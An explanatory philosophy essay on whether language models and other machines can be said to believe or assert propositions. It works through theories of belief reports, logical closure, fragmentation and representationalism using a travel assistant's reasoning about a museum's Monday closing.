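# Whether a Machine Can Be Said to Believe or Assert That Something Is the Case

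## What a belief report says, and three ways a machine might have propositional content

A belief report is a sentence of the form "S believes that p", such as "Galileo believed that the earth moves" or "the assistant believes that the museum is closed". Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how such sentences work and what makes them true of people. The question of whether they can also be true of machines is newer, and people ask it more often now that chatbots answer in ordinary sentences. The answer depends partly on how the machines work and partly on what a belief is, which philosophers still disagree about.

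"Belief" has a wide sense here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as, roughly, the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. A belief need not involve reflection or doubt. For example, ordinary adults believe that they have heads.

### Propositions, attitudes and vehicles

The words after "believes" form a that-clause, which expresses a proposition. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. Galileo, who spoke Italian, and an English speaker today can therefore both believe that the earth moves. A proposition is true or false according to how the world is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* adds that a proposition has its truth conditions necessarily. The English words "the earth moves" might have meant something else, but the colour of snow could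 not have made the proposition that the earth moves true.

Believing is one of many propositional attitudes, the states that we report with a verb and a that-clause, such as hoping that the museum is open or doubting that it is. Belief differs from desire in its direction of fit. A belief is mistaken if the world does not match it, whereas a desire is merely unsatisfied.

The choice of words in a that-clause can affect whether a belief report is true. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is strong, although Superman is Clark Kent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses her case to set out a puzzle that the logician Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. The puzzle matters for machines too, because a reporter may choose words that correspond to no distinction the machine makes.

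Frege took propositions to be abstract objects, outside space and time. On the usual assumptions, such objects cannot cause anything, yet beliefs seem to. In one of the Stanford entry's examples, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for several days, and then tells a daughter when a video about molluscs comes on. Something in Kai's head presumably kept the information in the meantime. Philosophers therefore distinguish a state's content, which is what the state represents about the world, from its vehicle, which is the physical or computational item that carries the content. Ink, magnetised metal and nerve cells could all carry the content that snails are hermaphrodites. A vehicle need not resemble its content, so a sentence about a red door can be written in black ink.

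Kai's case also shows the difference between a standing belief and an occurrent one. In a simpler example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent while she has it in mind, perhaps as she watches a sparrow, and standing the rest of the time. An occurrent judgment happens at a particular time, while a standing belief can last for decades, through sleep and through years when nothing brings it to mind.

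Believing also differs from asserting, which is something one does, usually in front of others. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason not to say so, and a liar asserts what he does not believe. The philosopher Saul Kripke connected the two with a principle he called disquotation, under which someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Applying the principle to a chatbot would require knowing what sincerity, reflection and competence amount to in a chatbot, so the principle alone does not let us infer a belief from a printed sentence.

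### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how it works in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes a result, called an activation, to the next layer. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve these predictions over a huge body of text, often trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on human rankings of its responses, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring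 from the training objective that predicting tokens is all such a system does, because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe it.

The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model, and the activations last only as long as the processing. So the weights are the obvious place to look for a standing belief, and the activations for an occurrent judgment. Information can also be stored in the text of the conversation, which the network takes as input at each step.

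### Three claims about content

Someone who says that a machine "has propositional content" could mean any of the following.

- (a) The that-clause in the reporter's sentence expresses a proposition.
- (b) The machine is in a state that is true or false according to how the world is.
- (c) The machine contains a part that carries that proposition, perhaps with a structure that matches the structure of the sentence.

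For (b) to support a particular report, the state must be one that would be mistaken if the reported proposition were false, not just if some other proposition were.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) credited a simple thermostat with three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He admitted that he did so partly to provoke. He allowed the thermostat no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo. Suppose someone reports anyway that the thermostat believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The that-clause expresses a proposition, so (a) holds, as it does for any report with a meaningful that-clause, even one about a stone. But nothing in the thermostat would be mistaken if Napoleon had won, so (b) fails.

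"The room is too cold" is a better candidate. The thermostat has a state that its designers intended for cold rooms, but if the sensor drifts, it can enter that state in a warm room. Millière and Buckner require that a genuine representation can be wrong in this way. Their example is a frog with a neural state that flies usually trigger but bees sometimes do too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent fly-or-bee and could never be wrong. Most theories avoid this result by appealing to the state's function, which evolution, learning or (for some artificial systems) a designer's intentions can determine. On that account, the thermostat plausibly satisfies (b) for the room's temperature, in a modest way.

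It satisfies (c) only in part. A strip of metal that bends with the temperature carries the content, but it has no separate parts that stand for the room and for coldness. McCarthy wrote that the internal structure of the sentence is "a part of our language, not its".

A road map shows more clearly that (b) can hold without (c). If a map puts the museum north of the river and the museum is actually south of it, the map is wrong. But the same marks also put the museum west of the cathedral and two kilometres from the station, and no part of the map represents only that the museum is north of the river. Moving the museum symbol changes all these relations together. In a list of sentences, by contrast, one can change a sentence about a mountain's position and leave every other sentence as it was until somebody works out the consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.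 Blumson's *Mental Maps* quotes the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who write that maps have "no natural minimum unit of truth-assessable representation".

Philosophers dispute how far maps differ from language. Elisabeth Camp (2018) argues that propositions have a digital, universal, asymmetrical and recursive structure, and that there is little evidence of these features in maps, although many maps do have a formal semantics and a logic. Blumson disagrees. The map of Sydney recurs inside the maps of New South Wales and of Australia, much as a word recurs in many sentences, and contour lines follow a recursive rule, since each stands for a height one fixed interval above or below its neighbour. But even if Blumson is right about the structure, the piece of map that shows the museum north of the river also shows how far north it is, so the map would still lack a part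 for just that one proposition. Claim (c) is worth asserting only if it requires such a part, since otherwise the whole map would count as the part. Nobody thinks that a road map believes anything, and its meaning depends on its makers and readers. Maps matter here because several philosophers, including David Lewis, have thought that a believer's information might be organised like a map.

Both gaps can appear in a chatbot. If it prints "The museum is closed on Mondays", the sentence has a meaning in English whatever happened inside the network, and a reporter can reuse it in a that-clause. It is a further question whether any state of the network would be mistaken if the museum opened on Mondays. Millière and Buckner say that next-token prediction is not, on the face of it, a suitable objective for giving internal states the function of tracking the world. They also cite an argument by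 Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can supply that function, because it selects states for their contribution to factually accurate answers. Even if this argument works and the chatbot satisfies (b), the information about Mondays might be spread across a great many weights that also serve other answers, with no part that carries this one proposition. A standard example of something similar in older programs is a chess program that nearly always tries to get its queen out early, although its programmers wrote no such instruction and the program stores nothing from which one could quickly derive it.

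The opposite worry about (c) is that the chatbot may satisfy it too easily. Once the chatbot has printed the sentence about Mondays, the text of the conversation contains that sentence, with exactly the right structure. But if a user types "The museum is on the moon", the text contains that sentence too. So a vehicle with the right content is not enough for belief, and those who think that belief requires one also require that the system use it as believers use what they believe.

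### The museum on Monday

One example will serve from here on. A travel assistant, built on a language model, is helping someone plan a trip, and it has output two sentences:

- M: "The museum is closed on Mondays."
- D: "5 October 2026 is a Monday."

From these follows

- C: "The museum is closed on 5 October 2026."

For C to follow strictly, M has to mean that the museum is closed on every Monday. In ordinary speech, M might still count as true if the museum opened on Mondays that are public holidays, and then M and D could both be true and C false. On the strict reading, the inference has a simple form: for every day x, if x is a Monday, the museum is closed on x; 5 October 2026 is a Monday; so the museum is closed on 5 October 2026. Inferring C from M and D then requires no further fact about the museum.

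Printing M once is weak evidence that the assistant believes M, because choosing tokens usually involves chance and another run might produce the opposite. One could check whether the assistant gives the same answer when the question is worded differently, and whether it leaves the museum out when it plans a Monday outing. One could also look inside the network for a state that carries M, and check whether altering that state changes the answers. These tests may disagree, and it is not obvious which should then decide whether the assistant believes M.

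McCarthy proposed criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The set should be as consistent as possible, change reasonably as new information arrives, and make the machine's behaviour look fairly rational given its goals. Any sentences the machine produces that we can interpret as assertions should be among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. He did not assume that the machine stores any sentences. On these criteria, there is a decent case that the assistant believes M, provided that the rest of its behaviour fits.

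It is harder to say whether the machine then believes C. McCarthy wanted the set of beliefs to contain "sufficiently 'obvious'" consequences of some of its members, and C looks obvious enough. We treat people in a similar way. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, but it is implausible that they store each of these beliefs separately. Philosophers call such beliefs implicit. One proposal is that we implicitly believe whatever we could swiftly derive from our explicit beliefs. Because swiftness is a matter of degree, this proposal does not precisely settle what someone believes.

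Suppose the assistant, with M and D both on the screen, recommends visiting the museum on 5 October. It may believe M and D but have failed to put them together, as people sometimes do, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Or it may never have believed M. Its output fits either description, and choosing between them requires some view of what believing is.

Representationalism is the view that the assistant believes M only if it has an internal representation that means M and plays the role of a belief. Interpretivism is the view that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. In Daniel Dennett's version, the assistant believes M if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that believes M, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. Dispositionalism is the view that to believe M is to be disposed to act and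 respond as someone who believes M does. In the version considered here, the proposition only measures those dispositions, much as a number measures a temperature. A fourth view is that machines have no beliefs, or have only what David Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes M if we can interpret its behaviour as believing M, whether or not it really does.

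## Why belief reports are not closed under logical consequence

The assistant recommended the museum for 5 October 2026. If anyone who believes M (the museum is closed on Mondays) and D (5 October 2026 is a Monday) thereby believes C (the museum is closed on 5 October), this recommendation is strong evidence that the assistant does not believe both M and D. If someone can believe M and D without believing C, the recommendation is much weaker evidence.

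In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly calls a set closed under a relation when its members bear that relation only to other members. A person's beliefs would be closed under logical consequence if that person also believed everything that followed from them. Hardly anyone thinks people's beliefs are closed in this way, but the standard formal treatment of belief implies that they are. Philosophers who try to repair that treatment disagree about what has gone wrong when someone misses a consequence.

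### Hintikka's definition

The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed the standard treatment of belief reports in 1962. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On Hintikka's definition, S believes p if and only if p is true in every possible world compatible with what S believes. If S has no idea whether it is raining in Lima, then it is raining there in some of these worlds and not in others, so S believes neither that it is raining there nor that it is not.

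The definition starts from the set of worlds compatible with S's beliefs and specifies which belief reports are true given that set. It does not explain belief in other terms, since "what S believes" appears on both sides.

A model with four worlds is enough for the museum. Suppose that the museum closes on exactly one day a week, either Monday or Tuesday, and that 5 October 2026 is either a Monday or a Tuesday. (The date is in fact a Monday, but a different calendar could have made it a Tuesday.)

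| World | Closing day | 5 October 2026 | M | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | Monday | true | true | true |
| 2 | Monday | Tuesday | true | false | false |
| 3 | Tuesday | Monday | false | true | false |
| 4 | Tuesday | Tuesday | false | false | true |

Closure now follows in a few steps.

1. If S believes M, then only worlds 1 and 2 can be compatible with what S believes, because M is false in the others.
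2. If S believes D, then only worlds 1 and 3 can be.
3. So if S believes both, only world 1 is left.
4. C is true in world 1.
5. So C is true in every world compatible with what S believes, and by the definition S believes C.

The same reasoning works for any premises and conclusion. Each belief rules out worlds, and if q follows from some of S's beliefs, then q is true in every world those beliefs leave open. The derivation doesn't depend on how clever or attentive S is.

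This definition also implies that everybody believes every truth of arithmetic, because those truths hold in every possible world. And if S's beliefs cannot all be true together, no world is compatible with them. Every proposition is then trivially true in all compatible worlds, because there are none, so by this definition S believes everything. Philosophers call these results the problem of logical omniscience.

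Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, give the example of Mary, who writes on a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. It seems right to report that Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 7. But Mary has no concept of an imaginary number, and it seems wrong to report that she believes that i to the power i is imaginary, where i is the square root of minus one. (It is a real number, about 0.208.) On Hintikka's definition both reports are true, because no possible world is compatible with her answers.

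### Counterexamples

Fermat's last theorem follows from axioms that most mathematicians already accepted in 1950, but nobody had a proof until the 1990s. A mathematician in 1950 could accept all the axioms and have no opinion about the theorem. Hintikka's definition of belief rules this out, because it implies that anyone who believes the axioms also believes everything that follows from them.

Jago (2024), in *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics*, gives a more familiar case. Two people play chess under a rule that a draw counts as a win for Black. At every point in the game, one of them has a strategy guaranteed to win, and which strategy it is follows from the rules and the position. Both players know the rules and can see the board, but except in some endgames, nobody has worked out such a strategy.

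Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong and does not believe that Clark Kent is. On the usual view of names, "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" are true in the same possible worlds, so Hintikka's definition cannot make one report true and the other false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a converse of Kripke's disquotation principle to support the ordinary verdict that Lois lacks the second belief. On this converse, someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently withholds acceptance from a sentence does not believe what it expresses. Lois withholds acceptance from "Clark Kent is strong". She is not being irrational, and more computing power would not help her as it would the chess players, because no amount of logic would tell her that the two names belong to one man.

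Strictly, Lois's case counts against closure under necessary consequence, where q follows from p if q is true in every possible world where p is. "Clark Kent is strong" does not follow from "Superman is strong" by logic alone, because the inference also needs the premise that they are the same person. The difference matters when we test machines. If the museum has an official name and a nickname, the assistant might say it is closed on Mondays when asked about it by one name and open when asked by the other. The assistant may have reasoned correctly without knowing that both names refer to the same museum.

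The preface paradox is harder to blame on ignorance or lack of time. Makinson (1965) describes an author who believes each of the statements in a new book. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that at least one statement in the new book is false. Holding all these beliefs seems rational. But if belief were closed under conjunction, the author would believe the contradiction that all the statements are true and not all of them are. More intelligence would not help, because the author already sees how these beliefs are related.

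Suppose believing a claim means giving it a credence, or degree of belief, of at least 0.9. S gives M a credence of 0.93 and D a credence of 0.95, and treats them as independent. S then believes M and believes D. But S's credence in their conjunction is 0.93 × 0.95, or about 0.88, so S does not believe that M and D are both true. S's credence in C is slightly higher, because C is also true in world 4, where M and D are both false. That adds 0.07 × 0.05, which brings the credence in C to about 0.887, still below 0.9. So S believes both premises but not the conclusion, and has made no mistake.

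The small doubts add up. If S's doubts about M and D never overlapped, S's credence in the conjunction would be 0.88. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 0.93, which is enough for belief. The effect is much larger for a whole book. An author who has a credence of 0.99 in each of 300 independent statements should have a credence of about 0.05 that they are all true and about 0.95 that at least one is mistaken. By the same threshold, the author believes each statement and also believes the preface's claim that the book contains a mistake.

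Not everyone accepts that belief is just high credence. Many people hesitate to say they believe their lottery ticket will lose, although they think it overwhelmingly likely. Raising the threshold for belief to 1 would restore closure under conjunction, but hardly anyone is certain of a museum's opening hours, so hardly anyone would count as having beliefs about them. Makinson's author is a counterexample to closure whether or not a threshold is the right explanation.

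### Which closure principles are plausible

These cases leave weaker principles standing, some of them quite plausible.

One principle is closure under recognised implication, on which anyone who believes p and recognises that p implies q also believes q. This is close to right for a single premise, at least while the person has both in mind. It would be odd to say that a visitor believes the museum is closed every Monday, sees that this implies it is closed on the first Monday in October, and does not believe it is closed then. The principle is less secure with more than one premise. S, with credences of 0.93 and 0.95, may see that M and D together imply C.

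Most of the philosophical literature on "closure" concerns a different principle, about knowledge. In Alspector-Kelly's formulation, if you know P, and believe Q because P deductively implies it, then you know Q. This principle applies only when you believe Q, so it could be true even if people often failed to believe the consequences of what they know.

Closure under conjunction means that someone who believes p and believes q also believes p and q. This is a reasonable assumption when they are considering the two claims together and have little doubt about them. It fails for 300 claims, and the numerical case suggests that it can fail for two.

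The safest inference from one belief report to another is from a conjunction to its parts. If a visitor believes that the museum is closed on Mondays and the café is open, then they believe that the museum is closed on Mondays. This inference holds if belief is high credence, because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts.

People do not seem to believe everything that follows from even a single belief of theirs. Jago repeats an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In 1700, King William III of England believed that he could avoid war with France. It follows from what he believed that he could avoid nuclear war with France. But William had no grasp of what nuclear war was, so it seems wrong to say he believed he could avoid it. For the same reason, it seems wrong to say he believed that he could avoid either war or nuclear war. So the step from believing p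 to believing "p or q" looks doubtful when q introduces something new.

### Stalnaker and divided belief states

Stalnaker kept Hintikka's coarse-grained account of content, on which a proposition is a set of possible worlds and two sentences true in the same worlds express the same proposition. On this account, there is only one necessarily true proposition, and everyone believes it. He therefore had to explain why people seem not to believe some mathematical truths.

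Part of his answer was that they are really ignorant about words. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives the example of someone who walks around in a T-shirt and says "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". This person knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but does not know which temperature the words "50 degrees Fahrenheit" pick out. Something similar may be true of D. The weekday of 5 October follows from the weekday of one date and the lengths of the months, so someone who does not know it may just be unsure how our labels for days line up.

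This explanation does not cover every case. Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 whenever the sum of its digits is, and she could not have said at any step that she was learning a new fact, even one about words. *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* defends the explanation for mathematics but grants that it still implies that people know too much if their knowledge of sentences is closed under entailment. Soysal, who wrote the paper, therefore combines the explanation with a computational model of belief.

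The other part of Stalnaker's answer was that a person can have several belief states, each guiding different activities. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could hold these inconsistent beliefs because different parts of his belief system came into play on different occasions and never all at once.

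This account fits the museum example. Suppose one of the assistant's belief states guides its answers about opening hours and leaves worlds 1 and 2 open, while another guides its answers about the calendar and leaves worlds 1 and 3 open. M is true in worlds 1 and 2, and D is true in worlds 1 and 3, so the assistant believes both. But C is false in worlds 2 and 3, so neither state includes C. Combining the two states leaves only world 1 open, and the assistant then believes C. We would expect such an assistant to recommend the museum for 5 October and then correct itself when someone reminds it of M and D together.

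Each belief state is still closed under logical consequence. As Jago points out, on this approach people believe every logical truth and everything that follows from any single belief, so the William III case is still a problem. Schwarz objects that a bare division into states does not predict where people will fail, since they can usually put two or three facts together but not seven or eight. He thinks the real difficulty lies in retrieving information in the format a task requires. With a list of museums and their closing days, you can see at a glance when one museum is closed, but you have to read the whole list to find every museum that is closed on Monday.

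Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop the idea further by representing one state of mind with a family of credence functions, each tied to a condition under which the person makes a choice. They assume that successive batches of obvious logical information become available as the person's attention shifts. This fits the museum example better than two sealed states do, because an assistant whose attention turned from opening hours to dates would gradually come to see that C follows. On this account, as on Stalnaker's, the premises can count as believed, and the failure lies in how the believer accesses information.

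### Finer contents

Another option is to treat propositions as more fine-grained than sets of worlds. On structured views, a proposition has parts, roughly as a sentence does. M would consist of the museum and the property of being closed on Mondays, and C of the museum and the property of being closed on 5 October 2026. These are different propositions, so the assistant can believe M and D without believing C.

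But on such a view, it can also believe that M and D are both true without believing M. Structure alone guarantees no closure, so any closure we find must come from the believer's psychology. Tancredi and Sharvit argue that structured propositions also handle the case of Mary poorly, since it seems right to say that she believes that 2 + 2 = 7, although she never wrote it.

Their proposal is that "S believes that p" is true when whoever judges the report could infer p by hypothetically accepting some of S's beliefs and adding premises of their own where needed. For example, we can say that Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 5, because she believes that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and we know that 1 + 4 = 5. This seems to capture something about how people talk, but it could make reports about machines misleading. If the assistant believes M but has no information about the calendar, a reporter who knows D could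 infer C and truly report, on this proposal, that the assistant believes that the museum is closed on 5 October. The report would be a poor guide to what the assistant will recommend, because the inference depends on D, which the reporter knows and the assistant doesn't.

Other philosophers still use sets of worlds but include impossible ones. Suppose we add a world 5, in which M and D are true and C is false. If the assistant's beliefs leave open worlds 1 and 5, then it believes M and D but does not believe C. We can still define logical consequence using only the possible worlds, so the logic does not change. With enough impossible worlds, we can model any failure of closure.

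Schwarz finds the appeal to impossible worlds unhelpful because it misdescribes the failure. World 5 would be one where the museum is closed on every Monday, 5 October is a Monday, and the museum is open on 5 October. It is hard to believe that someone who forgets to check the date takes such a world seriously. Their problem, as Schwarz puts it, is "one of access, not ignorance". A defender could reply that impossible worlds are only a device for keeping track of who believes what, but such a device would record the failure without explaining it.

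Another puzzle is how much failure of closure to allow. Any consequence, however remote, can be reached by a chain of trivial steps, so anyone who believes the premises but misses a remote consequence must fail to believe the result of some trivial step. Yet for any particular trivial step, it seems that a rational person who believed the premises would believe the conclusion. Jago compares this to the paradox of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. He argues that such failures are always indeterminate, so we can never identify a trivial step where someone definitely believes the premises and definitely does not believe the conclusion.

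Inferring C from M and D is about as trivial as inference gets. If Jago is right, an assistant that has M and D in plain view but does not believe C is not a clear case of someone believing M and D. That seems too strict for an assistant that never connected the date with the opening hours, and Jago accepts that people often fail to combine separate beliefs. Jago's view is more convincing for an assistant that considers C directly, with M and D in view, and denies it. Jago says that when people accept both premises of such an inference and reject its conclusion, we have reason to wonder whether they mean something unusual by their words.

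### Subject matter

Subject-matter accounts explain why some closure principles seem right and others wrong. The philosopher Stephen Yablo suggested that belief reports are sensitive to what a proposition is about, as well as to where it is true. Jago develops the idea with truthmakers, which are states of the world that are wholly relevant to making a sentence true. The museum's being closed on Mondays makes M true. Adding the café's being open gives a larger state that still guarantees M, but part of that state is irrelevant to M.

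On this account, one proposition is part of another when every truthmaker of the larger proposition contains a truthmaker of the smaller one, and every truthmaker of the smaller one lies inside some truthmaker of the larger one. People believe whatever is part of their total belief state. M is part of "M and the café is open", so anyone who believes the conjunction believes M. But "M or the café is open" is not part of M, because one of its truthmakers, the café's being open, lies inside no truthmaker of M. So someone can believe M without believing the disjunction, and William III can believe that he will avoid war without having any belief about nuclear war.

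In Jago's basic version, anyone who believes M and believes D also believes their conjunction, so the account does not explain Makinson's author. Jago notes that adding Lewis's divided states would fix this. Even an undivided believer need not believe C. If we treat M as a long conjunction with one conditional for each day, then M includes the conditional "if 5 October is a Monday, the museum is closed on 5 October". Jago's system allows inconsistent states, including one in which 5 October both is and is not a Monday. Such a state makes both D and the conditional true (the conditional because its "if" part is false) without the museum being closed. So C is not part of M and D together. This gives the result we wanted, but for a reason that has little to do with the assistant, which was not confused about whether 5 October is a Monday.

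The accounts agree that someone who believes a conjunction believes its parts and differ on nearly everything else:

| Step | One set of possible worlds | Divided belief states | Credence of 0.9 or more | Subject matter (Jago) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "p and q" to p | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| From p, q to "p and q" | holds | can fail | can fail | holds |
| From p to "p or q" | holds | holds | holds | can fail |
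| From p, "if p then q" to q | holds | can fail | can fail | can fail |

Structured propositions and unrestricted impossible worlds guarantee none of these steps. For the assistant that recommends the museum for 5 October, divided belief states seem the best of these explanations, because they predict that the mistake disappears when the premises come together, which we could check. But Jago and Schwarz are right that a real reasoner's limits do not follow from any of these tidy principles.

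### Knowledge in distributed systems

Closure is an advantage for some purposes. Engineers who design distributed systems, in which processors work together by sending one another messages, often reason about what each processor knows. For example, once the sender of a data packet receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived, so it can safely discard its own copy. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) made this kind of reasoning precise.

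At any moment each processor has a local state, such as the contents of its memory. The global state consists of all the local states and the state of the environment. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) use a simple definition, by which a processor knows p if p is true in every global state of the system in which its local state is the same as now. Halpern and Moses generalise this so that a processor's knowledge can also depend on, for example, its whole history of messages. They do not claim that theirs is the only correct definition, and they say that for some applications it may be better to count a processor as knowing a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in its database.

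A controller for a sign on the museum's door might have one bit of memory, which its designers have ensured is 1 only when it is Monday and the door is locked. When the bit is 1, the controller knows that it is Monday, because it is Monday in every global state in which the bit is 1. It also knows that the door is locked, that it is Monday and the door is locked, and everything else that follows. The proof of closure is the same as before, with global states in place of possible worlds. If p and "if p then q" are both true in every global state that shares the controller's local state, then q is true in all of them too.

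So the controller knows indefinitely many propositions, although it has a single bit of memory and contains no sentences. Stanley Rosenschein saw this as an alternative to the usual approach in artificial intelligence, which he describes in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985). On the usual approach, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes a sentence stating the fact, or if someone can use the machine's rules to derive such a sentence from others that it encodes. On Rosenschein's approach, called situated automata, knowledge is a correlation between the machine's state and the state of its environment. Rosenschein and Kaelbling point out in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986) that this kind of knowledge can satisfy S5, a standard logic of knowledge, without any stored formulas. One axiom of S5 is that knowledge is closed under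 consequence.

Fagin and colleagues call their notion of knowledge external. It is a tool for the designer, and they say that a processor cannot answer questions on the basis of it. Halpern and Moses add that a processor need not be aware of what it knows or compute anything to know it. Even a processor that is always in the same state knows, in this sense, every fact that is true throughout the system. Such knowledge should not be taken to show that the controller has indefinitely many beliefs.

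This kind of knowledge cannot be false either. If the bit is 1 while the door is open, the designers were wrong about which global states could occur, but the controller does not falsely know that the door is locked. Claim (b) requires a state that can be mistaken, so a correlation alone does not satisfy it. The bit would also need something like the function of indicating that the door is locked.

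The same applies to the travel assistant. Suppose that M and D enter the conversation only from a source that never makes mistakes, and that the assistant's local state includes the text of the conversation. Then C is true in every global state in which the assistant has that local state. So, in Halpern and Moses's sense, the assistant knows that the museum is closed on 5 October, even though it recommends going there.

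### Explicit and implicit belief

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque 1984) distinguishes explicit beliefs, which someone actively holds to be true, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that would have to be true if the explicit beliefs were. Hintikka's definition is a good account of implicit belief, but explicit belief needs a weaker logic. Levesque's sense of "implicit" is much wider than the one in which we implicitly believe what we could quickly derive. Someone who explicitly accepts the axioms of mathematics implicitly believes Fermat's last theorem only in Levesque's sense.

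Logicians have proposed several accounts of which consequences become explicit. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, which presents logics for "humans (or machines) with limited reasoning capabilities", includes a logic in which people must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs involving it. This would deal with the case of William III. Jago objects that someone who doesn't know what a babirusa is can still see that either babirusas are mammals or they are not. In the awareness logic, anyone who believes this must be aware of the concept of a babirusa. If rational people believe every sentence of that form, they are aware of every concept, so the logic again treats them as omniscient.

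Kaplan and Schubert (2000) consider the question "Is 97 a prime number?" Most people who can answer it correctly need some time to think, and the longer they take, the more likely they are to say that they worked out the answer rather than that they knew it all along. This suggests that explicit belief depends partly on how easily someone can produce and use an answer, which is a matter of degree.

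An assistant that recommends the museum for 5 October may still explicitly believe M and D, and believe C only implicitly. If missing C were enough to show that it did not believe M, we would also have to deny that ordinary people have many of their beliefs. How much the mistake counts against the assistant depends on the rest of its behaviour. If it leaves the museum out of its other Monday plans and corrects itself as soon as someone mentions the date, it has a much better claim to believe M than if it keeps recommending the museum on Mondays. But a system that hardly ever drew obvious consequences would give us little reason to say that it believed the premises, particularly if, as Dennett thinks, we ascribe beliefs in order to make rational sense of behaviour.

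The assistant does not explicitly believe C just because C follows from what it believes or from information in its local state. Suppose the user asks, "Are you sure it's open that day?", and the assistant writes out M and D, infers C, and withdraws its recommendation. We would naturally say that it has now worked out that the museum is closed on 5 October. If the assistant has beliefs at all, it acquired this one only after making the recommendation.

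## The view that a believer needs an internal state with the content believed

If the assistant came to believe C (the museum is closed on 5 October 2026) only after it wrote out M and D and drew the conclusion, then something about it changed at that point. Representationalism has a simple explanation, which is that the assistant had no internal representation of C that played the role of a belief until it drew the conclusion. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept some form of representationalism.

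### Fodor's internal sentences

Jerry Fodor developed the best-known version in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). He held that people think in an internal language whose sentences are physical structures in the brain. On his view, S believes that p if and only if S stands in a particular computational relation to an internal sentence that means p. Wanting p to be true is a different relation to a sentence with the same meaning. Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes. A system treats the sentences in its "belief box" as information to reason from, and it tries to make the sentences in its "desire box" true. The boxes stand for ways of processing a sentence, not locations in the brain.

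Fodor modelled reasoning on what computers do. A program can take any two sentences of the forms "every F is G" and "a is F" and write "a is G", using only the shapes of the symbols, not their meanings. The new sentence is true whenever the first two are, so a purely physical process can make logically valid inferences.

This also explains why belief is not closed under logical consequence. Suppose the assistant's belief box contains a sentence for M, "for every day x, if x is a Monday, the museum is closed on x", and a sentence for D, "5 October 2026 is a Monday". To reach C, some process has to select these two sentences from everything in the box, replace x with "5 October 2026" to get "if 5 October 2026 is a Monday, the museum is closed on 5 October 2026", and then use D to infer "the museum is closed on 5 October 2026". Unless this happens, the box contains no sentence that means C,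 so the assistant believes M and D but not C.

Fodor's theory allows for the failures of access that Schwarz described, because a sentence can be in the belief box without any process retrieving it. But the theory does not by itself predict which consequences a system will miss. It still requires a believer to draw some consequences, though no particular one, because a sentence that never affected any inference or action would not play the role of a belief.

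Lois Lane is a harder case for Fodor's definition. She has an internal sentence that means that Superman is strong. If "Clark Kent is strong" expresses the same proposition, then her sentence also means that Clark Kent is strong, and by the definition she believes it. To defend the definition, a representationalist must reply either that the two propositions differ or that a belief report gives information about the believer's internal sentence as well as its content. Either reply can work.

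### The argument from systematic thought

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the internal representations are sentences, citing a pattern in what people can think. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. By contrast, a tourist who has memorised "Where is the museum?" from a phrasebook may be unable to say anything else about museums. We would expect the link between the two thoughts about the dog and the cat if thoughts have parts that recombine, as sentences do, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were a single unstructured item.

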